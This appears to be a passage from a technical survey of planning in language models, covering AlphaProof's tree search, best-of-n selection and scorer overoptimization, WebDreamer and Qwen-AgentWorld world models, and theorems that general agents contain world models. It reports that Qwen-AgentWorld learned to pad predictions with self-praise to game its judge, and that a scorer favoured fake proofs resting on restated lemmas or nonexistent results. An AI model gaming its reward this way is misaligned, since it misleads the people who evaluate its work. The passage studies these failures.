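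Developers had obvious reasons to do more outcome training. DeepSeek named software engineering and tool use as areas where it had barely applied the method and planned to expand it. A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training, so papers from 2025 may not describe the models for long. This is a fair objection to his evidence. Its strength is hard to judge because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how they divide computing between pretraining and outcome training for their leading models, or most details of the tasks and rewards.

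The line between the two stages has also become less clear. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that recent base models can solve difficult problems without worked examples in the prompt, even if only occasionally, and it describes a "reasoning stage" in the development of its own base model. Pretraining text also includes answers written by other language models. DeepSeek found many answers from OpenAI's models in the web pages it had collected for V3-Base. When such text comes from reasoning models, a new base model can learn by imitation what an older model learned from outcomes, and anyone comparing the base and trained versions will then attribute that ability to pretraining. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for the most widely used systems, because the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini do not release their base models.

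## AlphaProof: tree search guided by a language model

AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, has all four parts of a planning agent. Unlike DeepSeek-R1, it runs an explicit tree search while working on a problem, using a language model to suggest steps. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the system as a pretrained language model coupled with the board-game algorithm AlphaZero. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

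### Proof as a game for one player

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. While a proof is unfinished, Lean keeps a proof state, which lists the goals that still need a proof and the assumptions available for each. A tactic is a command that changes this state. For example, if the goal is to prove that n² + n is even for every natural number n, the induction tactic replaces it with two smaller goals: that the claim holds for 0, and that if it holds for k, it also holds for k + 1. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

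This makes proving a theorem resemble a board game in which proof states are the positions, tactics are the moves, and Lean enforces the rules. AlphaProof's network, a transformer with about 3 billion parameters, takes a proof state and outputs a policy, which suggests tactics with a probability for each, and a value, which predicts how many more tactics the proof will need. Each tactic carries a reward of −1 (Boulay, Moulin and Chai, *Alphaproof and the IMO*), so the objective favours short proofs.

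AlphaProof uses Lean as its world model. It determines what a tactic does by running it in Lean and reading the new proof state. Unlike the learned world model in V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot planner, Lean makes no prediction errors, so AlphaProof can search many steps deep and still have the correct proof state.

Induction creates two new goals and the prover must prove both, a complication that chess doesn't have. *AlphaProof Paper*, a set of reading notes on a blog post by co-author Julian Schrittwieser, explains that AlphaProof scores such a split by its hardest part. If the network predicts that one goal will take 1 more tactic and the other will take 4, the split is worth −4, and the route through induction is worth −5 because the induction tactic also subtracts a point. According to Chen and Jiang (2026) in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, the search works on the hardest goal first. This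 saves effort, since proofs of the easy goals are useless if the hard one is false.

### Choosing where to search next

At each proof state, the program has to decide which tactic to explore further. AlphaZero-style searches pick the one with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found so far after applying that tactic, and P is the probability the policy gave the tactic. N counts all visits to the current state, n counts the visits that went through this tactic, and the constant c sets how much the search explores.

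Suppose c = 1, N = 12, and values run from 0 to 1. The policy gave step A a high probability (P = 0.7), but the search has tried it 9 times with poor results (Q = 0.2). The policy gave step B a lower probability (P = 0.3), but the search has tried it 3 times with better results (Q = 0.5).

step A: 0.2 + 0.7 × 3.46 / 10 = 0.44

step B: 0.5 + 0.3 × 3.46 / 4 = 0.76

The search explores B next. It started with A because the policy rated A higher, but the results then outweighed that rating. The search can still come back to A, because A's bonus grows with √N while A goes unvisited, and B's bonus shrinks with each visit. If B's average stayed at 0.5, the search would visit B 17 times in a row and then return to A.

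Provers used this approach before AlphaProof. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) combined a policy's probabilities, visit counts and average values in a similar way, so that the search relies on the policy when it has few visits and on its own results when it has many. Without a language model to supply P, the search would have to consider a practically unlimited number of tactics, because a tactic can contain any mathematical expression.

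### Learning from its own proofs

People have written relatively few proofs in Lean, so DeepMind had to make its own training material. It fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The system produced many variations of each problem, for a total of 80 million formal statements according to Boulay and colleagues.

AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove these statements. Some translations were wrong, and trying to disprove statements let the system learn from false ones too. The network trained on each proof that Lean accepted, which made it more likely to suggest the tactics in that proof. A stronger network guides the search better, so the system solves harder problems in the next round. This is outcome-based training, as in DeepSeek-R1, but a tree search generates the attempts, and Lean checks every step instead of only the final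 answer.

DeepMind ran the same loop again separately for each of the hardest problems. The system generated variations of the problem, such as simplified or more general versions, and trained on those it could prove until it found a full solution to the original. This eases the sampling limit that R1 also faces. AlphaProof learns nothing from a problem it never proves, but it can prove some of the variations, which may need the same ideas.

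At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem out of the six problems set. One of them was the hardest of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below gold.

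The systems worked under different conditions from the contestants. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. Contestants have nine hours over two days, whereas the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for others. Hubert and colleagues report that the main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip) and that the training on variations took hundreds of TPU-days per problem. R1-Zero's whole training took about 4,200 chip-days, though on different chips.

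### Why ordinary text is harder to search

DeepSeek tried something similar for R1 in natural language and gave up. It prompted the model to mark the steps of its reasoning, ran a tree search over those steps guided by a pretrained value model, and trained both models on the results. The search could improve answers when the value model was good enough to start with. But repeated rounds of search and training didn't make the system much stronger, whereas AlphaZero's success depended on such repeated improvement.

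One of DeepSeek's two reasons was the number of possible continuations. A chess position has around 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.5 million sequences of four moves. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁰ possible sequences of four tokens, and four tokens rarely finish a sentence. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but many are sensible, and a lot of the sensible ones differ only in wording. DeepSeek capped the number of continuations at each point, which sometimes left the model with only poor ones to choose from.

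The other reason was that DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model, which guides the search by judging partial work. After each tactic, Lean states the remaining goals exactly, but after a paragraph of informal reasoning it is often unclear what remains to be shown or whether the paragraph is correct. Without reliable judgements of partial work, the search can't improve the results.

Larger steps help with the first problem, but they leave the search fewer points at which to choose between alternatives. Smaller steps allow more precise guidance but produce a larger tree, which takes more compute to search. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026), describes systems whose steps range from a short segment of reasoning to an entire solution that the model then rewrites.

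### Where search helps

Wei and colleagues find that tree search works best when a program can reliably check the final result, as in mathematics and programming. Studies in these areas routinely report gains of 10–40% over greedy decoding, in which a model writes one answer by always choosing the most likely next token. Search adds little to a good ordinary method in open-ended writing or on easy problems. When checking takes a lot of computation, too little is left for exploring. If the scores that guide the search are only weakly related to correctness, more search can make answers worse.

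However, greedy decoding is a weak baseline because it uses far less computation. In *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026) gave each method the same number of output tokens per problem. A learned reward model scored the candidates, and the program returned the highest-scoring finished answer. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over three trials.

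| Method | MATH500 (hardest level), 10,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens | AIME 2024 and 2025, 10,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 22.4% | 22.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Repeated sampling | 39.3% | 45.0% | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| Standard tree search | 33.3% | 43.0% | 3.9% | 8.9% |
| Budget-guided tree search | 39.3% | 44.3% | 7.2% | 10.6% |

On MATH500, standard tree search nearly doubled the greedy score, but writing several complete answers separately and choosing one did slightly better. Tree search did better on the harder AIME problems, although the gap between 5.6% and 8.9% is two problems out of 60. Much of tree search's apparent advantage over greedy decoding thus comes from making several attempts and selecting one. The budget-guided version, Miyamoto and colleagues' own method, explores widely at first and concentrates on finishing promising answers as tokens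 run out.

### How far selection moves a model

The simplest way to select is best-of-n: sample n answers and keep the one that scores highest. There is a simple limit on how far this can move the model's distribution over answers. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be the probability that a random answer scores lower than a given one. For a single sample, u is evenly spread between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, since the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two is

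∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ties between answers can only make it smaller. For n = 16, the limit is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats, which is 2.6 bits. It takes about 2,800 samples to reach the 10 bits of selection in the earlier example of outcome training.

As with outcome training, a small amount of selection can still favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong but gets the top mark from the scorer. The chance of choosing such an answer is 0.1% with a single sample, 1.6% with the best of 16, and 63% with the best of 1,000. The scorer's error rate on typical answers stays the same, but heavier selection makes it more likely that the chosen answer is one the scorer gets wrong.

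Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023). They treated one large reward model as the true judge and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they selected harder on a small model's score, the true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the change in the true score followed

d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β depend on the scorer. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, and selection beyond that point does harm even though the measured score keeps going up.

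### An exact checker still needs the right statement

Lean's proof checker will reject a false proof no matter how many attempts a system makes, unless the checker has a bug. But a checker that only answers yes or no gives little guidance during the search, because every unfinished proof gets the same answer.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a later DeepMind system for open research problems. The system keeps a population of partial proofs and develops the best ones. To rank them, a cheaper language model compares partial proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and its verdicts are converted into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The ratings only determine which partial proofs to develop, and Lean checks whether a proof is valid.

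When the researchers looked at the partial proofs that the learned scorer had rated highest for problems the system had failed to solve, many only appeared to be close. Often they left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when the prompt explicitly warned against this. Others relied on "known" results that did not exist. A system without Lean might have presented these proofs as solutions, but here they only wasted computing time.

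The design came from AlphaEvolve, a 2025 DeepMind system that searches over programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores the result, and the best programs go into the prompts for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method. Its evaluator returns a graded score, such as speed, so unlike Lean it can favour partial improvements. AlphaEvolve has an objective and a search, but it doesn't need to predict what a program will do because it can run the program.

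An exact checker only checks the statement it receives. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a Lean prover on 236 conjectures listed as open, and it settled eight. It also found short disproofs of several statements that didn't match what their authors meant, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing hypothesis. Armstrong's robot exploited the same kind of gap, between the reward as written and the result its designers wanted. In mathematics the gap is fairly easy to close, since an expert can read one short statement and compare it with the original problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts do this for every Erdős problem their system solved. A statement of what a useful office assistant should do would be much longer and harder to check.

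### Olympiad gold without a tree

In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a gold-level score of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both used general reasoning models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the contest's time limits. Neither company described an AlphaProof-style tree search.

| System | Olympiad | Proofs written in | Explicit tree search | Result |
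|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | Formal language | Yes | 28 points, silver level |
| Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | English | None described | 35 points, gold level |
| OpenAI's experimental model | 2025 | English | None described | 35 points, gold level |
| Harmonic's Aristotle | 2025 | Lean | Yes | Gold level |
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | Lean | None imposed | All six problems solved |

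Tree search still worked in 2025. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, combined it with informal reasoning and also reached gold level that year, as *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports. But we can't tell from the table how much tree search contributed, because the systems used different language models and different amounts of computation. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) had already raised the question of whether proof search was necessary and found no systematic comparison with writing whole proofs at once.

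Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran their full system, with the rated population and AlphaProof as a tool, on 353 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each. They then tried a basic version on those nine, in which a language model writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. It also solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. The test favours the full system to some extent because it includes only problems that system had already solved, so the basic version could match it but not beat it. Nobody knows whether the basic version would have solved any of the other 344.

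Moalla and colleagues went further with h1, a similar loop that gives the model better tools for working with Lean. When an attempt fails, the model summarizes what it has proved and what went wrong, then continues from there. On five of the Erdős problems, with the same language model, a single long h1 attempt did at least as well as the full Nexus system in success and cost. In another test, an inexpensive model in h1 matched AlphaProof's score of 50 out of 100 research-level problems, at an estimated cost of less than $0.30 per problem. That second result is better evidence about progress in language models than about tree search, since AlphaProof's network is much older.

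A separate tree-search program therefore now seems optional for strong models with access to Lean, and at best a way to save money on hard problems. Repeated sampling is part of what replaced it. Google said that Deep Think explores several solutions in parallel and combines them before it answers. But in h1, one longer attempt was often cheaper than several shorter ones, so sampling and selection are not the whole explanation. Successful h1 attempts took as many as 1,123 rounds of summary and revision and 95 hours. A system that proposes, tests and drops approaches hundreds of times is still searching, even though no program stores a tree or calculates Q.

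The use of explicit tree search is a poor measure of how far language models have become planning agents, because developers can remove the tree while the system still tries and rejects alternatives. Removing the tree also makes the search harder to study. AlphaProof keeps a value and a visit count for every tactic it considers, so a researcher can look up why it preferred one over another. With a reasoning model, the researcher has to infer which alternatives it considered from its written working and the network's internal activity.

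## WebDreamer and Qwen-AgentWorld: language models that predict the results of actions

AlphaProof can look many steps ahead because it can run any tactic in Lean and read the exact result. An agent that works on websites can't experiment so freely, because it may be unable to undo a button press that places an order or creates an account. WebDreamer, a 2024 system from Ohio State University and the company Orby AI, has a language model predict what an action would do, instead of trying it to find out. Qwen-AgentWorld, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in June 2026, is a family of language models trained specifically to make such predictions. Both have a learned world model, which AlphaProof does not need and DeepSeek-R1 was never explicitly trained to have.

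### Imagining the next page

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, describe how WebDreamer chooses each action.

1. A language model reads the user's instruction and a screenshot of the current page, and proposes several actions, such as clicking a link or typing into a box.
2. The model discards proposals that look irrelevant.
3. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of what would change on the page.
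4. The model rates each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The program repeats the simulation and the rating, and takes the average.
5. The program carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page and starts again.

In one example, WebDreamer could open "Office Products", open "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box. It clicked "Electronics" because that option scored 0.8, which could be the average of three ratings of "complete" and two of "on track".

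V-JEPA 2-AC controls its robot arm with the same kind of loop, but it predicts arrays of numbers, whereas WebDreamer predicts sentences. WebDreamer has all four parts of a planning agent. Its objective is the user's instruction, its search compares a handful of actions, and in the main version GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, provides both the world model and the value estimate. WebDreamer normally looks only one action ahead, so it doesn't need a rule like AlphaProof's for choosing which branch to explore next.

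Using a language model as its own world model goes back to RAP (Reasoning via Planning), which Hao and colleagues published in 2023 and applied to self-contained problems such as stacking blocks and school mathematics. Gu and colleagues extended the approach to the open web.

The table compares the percentage of tasks WebDreamer completed with the percentages for two other agents. The reactive agent picks an action from the current page without simulating anything, and the tree-search agent explores by actually clicking.

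| Method | VisualWebArena (sandbox) | Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | Mind2Web-Live (live sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Tree search with real clicks | 26.2 | not run | not run |
| WebDreamer with GPT-4o as world model | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer with Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer with Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

On live websites, the GPT-4o version completed 11 more tasks than the reactive agent on a benchmark of 100 tasks, and 5 more on a benchmark of 104. These samples are small, and the automatic judge for the first benchmark agreed with people only 85% of the time.

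The tree search backtracks by resetting the website and repeating its earlier clicks, which works only in a sandbox. Nobody ran it on live sites, so we can't compare its results with WebDreamer's there. In the sandbox, the tree search completed slightly more tasks than WebDreamer but took much longer. An average task on the shopping site took the reactive agent 88 seconds, WebDreamer 179 seconds and the tree search 786 seconds.

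WebDreamer's predictions contributed to its advantage over the reactive agent, beyond any benefit from reconsidering its options. Gu and colleagues tested this by removing the simulation and having the model rate the candidate actions directly. This version did slightly better than the reactive agent but much worse than the full system.

### When the prediction is wrong

WebDreamer did worse when it simulated two or three steps ahead instead of one, though it still did better than the reactive agent. To simulate a second step, the model has to propose an action on a page it has only predicted, and it tended to propose useful actions whether or not that page offered them. Every route then looked promising, so the scores no longer separated good first clicks from bad ones.

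A weak world model can also cancel the benefit of planning. When WebDreamer used Qwen2-VL-7B, a small general-purpose model, as its world model, it completed one fewer task than the reactive agent on two of the three benchmarks. Gu and colleagues then trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 3.1 million records of web actions and their effects to produce Dreamer-7B, which performed nearly as well as GPT-4o.

Planning also makes the world model's errors matter more, because the planner picks the action with the highest score. Suppose ten candidate actions all have a true value of 0.5, and the world model adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each score. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the chosen action will score about 0.65 on average, or about 0.75 if there are 100 candidates. A planner therefore tends to pick actions whose results its world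 model overestimates, just as best-of-n sampling tends to pick answers that the scorer overrates.

### Learning what an environment does

Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, argue that work on language agents has concentrated almost entirely on the policy and neglected the world model. Their model predicts

ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₀, …, oₜ, a₀, …, aₜ)

where c is a description of the environment, the o's are the observations so far and the a's are the actions, including the one the agent has just taken. All of these are text, so the developers can train the model with the same next-token loss that they use in pretraining.

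Qwen-AgentWorld covers seven domains: terminals, software engineering, web search, Android phones, web browsers, desktop operating systems, and tools that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software. For phones, browsers and desktops, it predicts a text description of the screen instead of an image. The Qwen team gathered more than 10 million interaction trajectories by running agents on its own machines, cleaning up public logs and reusing material from its earlier agent training. The model comes in two versions, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, and was trained in three stages.

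- **Continued pretraining.** The model learned to predict the environment's side of each trajectory, and read specialist texts on subjects such as medicine and law. The loss skipped most of the uninformative output. When a tool merely echoed its input, for example, only 5% of the tokens counted.
- **Fine-tuning.** The model learned from 7,094 examples to reason in writing before it predicted.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A judge model rated predictions from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. For some examples a program also checked whether the prediction was correct. The team weighted the judge and the program nine to one.

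During the third stage, the model learned to raise its ratings by adding self-praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The team responded by using the exact checks as an anchor and telling the judge to accept only an exact match where a single answer was right. This kind of reward hacking could spread from a simulator to an agent, since an agent that practised in such a simulator would see success messages after actions that should have failed.

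Zuo and colleagues measured accuracy with a benchmark of 2,170 predictions, built from real sessions in which five strong models worked on established agent tasks. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real output. The prediction had to match exactly on anything the session determined, such as the contents of a file the agent had written. The version number of a preinstalled program only had to be plausible, and a timestamp only had to be in the right format and range.

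The larger Qwen-AgentWorld scored 58.7 out of 100, up from 54.7 for the model it started from and only slightly above GPT-5.4's 58.3. The smaller one rose from 47.7 to 56.4. Web search was hardest, with a best score of 37.8, because its results depend on facts about a changing web. The last training stage rewarded the same five qualities that the benchmark measures, so some of the improvement may come from learning to score well with this kind of judge. A better test is whether agents learn anything useful from the model.

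### A failed web request

In one example of terminal prediction, an agent types the command `curl -s localhost:3000 | python3 -m json.tool`, which requests data from a web server on the same machine and passes the reply to a program that formats it. The server needs Node.js, a program for running JavaScript, but the machine doesn't have it.

Qwen-AgentWorld works through the consequences in writing. Without Node.js the server never started, so nothing is listening on port 3000 and the request fails. The "-s" option suppresses curl's error message, so curl prints nothing and the second program receives empty input. Empty input isn't valid JSON, the data format that program expects, so the program stops with a JSONDecodeError. The model therefore predicts an error about badly formatted data, although the underlying fault is a missing package.

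In another session, the model had to predict a file's size from contents that the agent had displayed several turns earlier. It counted the characters, including line breaks, and correctly predicted 53 bytes. The model cannot work out some other outputs, such as a process number, by reasoning, so it can only give a value in the right format.

### Practice in a simulated world

People now use the term "world model" for several things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies it to learned simulators and to models that jointly predict observations and actions. Zuo and colleagues tried both kinds of model.

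In the first use, the agent and the world model are separate. The agent acts, Qwen-AgentWorld predicts what the environment would return, and reinforcement learning rewards the agent for completing the task. One experiment used OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that handle email, scheduling, files and similar chores. It trained a 35-billion-parameter agent in 4,000 simulated environments generated from a small set of real sessions. Another experiment trained an agent of the same size to use MCP tools. The table gives the agents' scores on benchmarks they had not trained on.

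| Benchmark | Before training | Simulator used for training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | 65.4 | Qwen3.6-Plus (general-purpose model) | 66.7 |
| Claw-Eval | 65.4 | Qwen-AgentWorld | 69.7 |
| QwenClawBench | 47.9 | Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.8 |
| QwenClawBench | 47.9 | Qwen-AgentWorld | 55.0 |
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | Qwen-AgentWorld, no control instructions | 31.5 |
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | Qwen-AgentWorld, with control instructions | 36.1 |
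| MCPMark | 21.5 | Qwen-AgentWorld, no control instructions | 24.6 |
| MCPMark | 21.5 | Qwen-AgentWorld, with control instructions | 33.8 |

The quality of the simulator mattered a lot. Practice inside Qwen3.6-Plus, which had no special training in prediction, helped very little. Even Qwen-AgentWorld was of little use for the MCP tasks until the team gave it control instructions. In these, the team described hidden facts, such as the contents of a database, and told the simulator to create difficulties, such as occasional errors and incomplete results. Zuo and colleagues think that without the instructions the simulator lacked the information to respond faithfully. But the instructions also made the practice harder, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from that and how much from better information.

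For web search, the team had Qwen-AgentWorld simulate invented worlds for an agent to practise in, including one in which 430 people had moved to Mars by 2030. In a fictional world, the agent can't answer from memory, and it won't mistake made-up search results for facts about the real world. Its score for correct entries on WideSearch, a test of filling in tables with information from the real web, rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent that practised with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the first 60 training steps.

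The two agents also learned to open different numbers of pages. The team designed the simulator to leave full answers out of its search summaries, so the agent that practised there went from opening an average of 2.5 pages per task to 4.0. Summaries from the live search engine were often enough, and the agent that used it went down to 1.5. The team wanted the agent to open more pages, and doing so helped on this test. But an accidental quirk of a simulator could shape an agent in the same way, and the developers might not notice.

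A simple bound shows how small errors add up. Suppose that after any history, the simulator's probabilities for the next observation differ from the real ones by at most ε in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. We can then pair simulated and real observations so that they agree with probability at least 1 − ε at each turn. Over T turns, whole sessions agree with probability at least (1 − ε)^T, so the agent's success rates in simulation and in reality satisfy

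| simulated success − real success | ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T

OpenClaw training allowed up to 50 turns per session. Over 50 turns, an error of 1% per turn can produce a gap of up to 39 percentage points, and an error of 0.1% can produce a gap of up to 5. These are worst cases, and many errors, such as a wrong timestamp, do no harm. But training rewards the agent for finding actions that succeed in the simulator, including any that would fail in reality. A simulator that is accurate on ordinary sessions may therefore be much less accurate on the ones the agent learns to produce.

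After training, the agent no longer needs the simulator. Like a DreamerV3 policy, it can act without looking ahead, even though a world model shaped its behaviour.

### One model that predicts and acts

In the second use, the same model learns both to predict the results of actions and to act as an agent. Zuo and colleagues took a 35-billion-parameter model that could already use tools and used reinforcement learning to train it only to predict environments' responses. Each exercise was a single prediction with no tool calls. They then tested the model as an agent without further training.

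The model's scores rose on all seven agent benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6%, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, from 42.2% to 47.4%. Its score for calling functions correctly rose from 62.3 to 71.3, although the prediction exercises included no function calling. The model was compared only with itself before this training, so other reinforcement learning of the same length might have produced some of these gains.

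The model's work on one task suggests how prediction training might help. The agent had to set up a mailing list on a mail server called Postfix, which rejected the list's address as an unknown user. Before the training, the model expected a mail-routing rule to be enough, and it tried one routing setup after another until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that Postfix would check whether the recipient existed before consulting any routing rule, so it added the address to the table of known recipients, which solved the problem. Zuo and colleagues also found that, in turns where the model explicitly predicted what would happen next, training raised the share of correct predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%.

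In the mail-server example, the agent looks ahead as it works. It writes down the likely result of an action and changes its plan, although no separate program runs a simulation or compares scores. Joint training doesn't require the agent to look ahead even in this way.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, train a model to act and to predict at the same time. When an agent learns by reinforcement, the environment responds to every action, but the usual algorithms learn only from the reward. Their method, PaW, also trains the agent to predict the responses:

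loss = L_RL + λ × L_WM

The first term is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and the second is the prediction loss. The weight λ is 1 minus the agent's average score on the task as a fraction of the maximum. λ is 0.8 when the agent averages 20% of the maximum and 0.1 when it averages 90%, so prediction counts most on the tasks where the agent scores lowest. PaW also learns only from the responses to actions the agent was relatively uncertain about.

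Many responses contain details that nobody could predict, such as random product codes. The usual loss for a token with predicted probability p is −log p, and its gradient with respect to the token's logit has size 1 − p. PaW uses 1 − p as the loss instead, which gives a gradient of size p(1 − p). For a token with a probability of 1%, this reduces the gradient from 0.99 to 0.0099, so training does little to make the model memorise unpredictable details.

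The table shows success rates on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. GiGPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to GRPO.

| Model and algorithm | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with PaW | WebShop | WebShop with PaW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 70.0% | 77.9% | 60.6% | 68.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 77.6% | 80.6% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
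| 7 billion parameters, GiGPO | 90.8% | 91.8% | 73.8% | 76.7% |

The gains are largest for the smallest model. On questions that require a search engine, the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model rose only from 43.9% to 44.8%. These models are all small by 2026 standards, and the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

An agent trained with PaW chooses its actions as an ordinary language model agent does, with no simulated steps. Inspecting the running system would reveal no calls to a world model, even though prediction helped shape the weights that select its actions. ECHO (Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) similarly adds a loss for predicting terminal output during reinforcement learning. According to Zuo and colleagues, ECHO roughly doubled performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

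Access to a separate world model doesn't guarantee the same benefit. Zuo and colleagues cite Qian and colleagues (2026), who found that current agents didn't use world models well as tools for planning ahead.

### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions an agent must learn how its environment works to become broadly capable, whether or not anyone trains it to predict. The environment must have a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent must also see the full state and always make the same choice in the same circumstances.

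The goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every one of these goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A researcher who can only watch the agent's choices can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

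√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof relies on giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose pressing a switch opens a door 70% of the time. The researcher offers the agent two ways to succeed over ten presses. If its first move is to the left, the door must open at most k times, and if its first move is to the right, the door must open more than k times. With k = 6, the right-hand option succeeds 65% of the time, so a perfect agent goes right. With k = 7, the left-hand option succeeds 62% of the time, so it goes left. Because the agent's choice changes between k = 6 and k = 7, the researcher can infer, without looking inside the agent, that the door opens on roughly seven presses in ten.

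For a transition that happens half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 reveals the probability to within 0.075. With δ = 0.9, the agent may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, and the error bound rises to 0.22. Longer goals, with n = 1,001, bring the bound back down to 0.07. So even an unreliable agent must have learned a good deal about its environment if it has some success at very long tasks.

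For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. If P is 0.001, the bound for δ = 0.1 and n = 101 is 0.0047, almost five times P, so an agent could satisfy the theorem and still treat the event as impossible. For example, if a person presses a stop button at one step in a thousand, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned about the button.

Richens and colleagues' result does not apply to short-sighted agents, whose goals must all come true immediately after their first action. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. That ranking is compatible with any value of a given transition probability, so nobody can recover the probabilities from the agent's choices.

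The condition that the agent does reasonably well on every goal is demanding. In a small experiment using a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely on some goals. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the other conditions. The agent may choose at random, as language models usually do, and may see only part of the environment. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two options reveals nothing by its choices but always gets at least half of the best possible chance of success.

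Cifuentes's result for hidden environments depends on stating the goals in terms of the real situation, including the parts the agent can't see. To choose well between turning on the light in a room it can't see into and doing another task, a robot must know how likely the switch is to work. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may not need to know the real situation. The proof also assumes the agent has unlimited time, and Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if delays were penalized.

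Richens and colleagues point out that these theorems don't show whether an agent uses its knowledge to plan. An agent could meet all the conditions of the original theorem just by looking up its actions in an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and every possible history. A researcher could reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices, but the agent would never predict or compare anything.

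Zuo and colleagues cite the theorem to support the idea that an agent that can predict results before acting can in principle do at least as well as one that can't. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it is about the information a successful policy contains, not the benefit of consulting predictions. It also doesn't apply directly to an agent on the real internet, where websites change and no agent is competent at every goal. To find out whether a particular language model plans, researchers have to study what happens inside its network.

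## Planning inside one network: Claude 3.5 Haiku and tests on unfamiliar games

A network may be able to plan without a separate planner. Researchers test this by finding a representation of something the network has not yet produced, changing it, and checking whether the steps leading up to that output change too. Anthropic's researchers did this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using a two-line poem.

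### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

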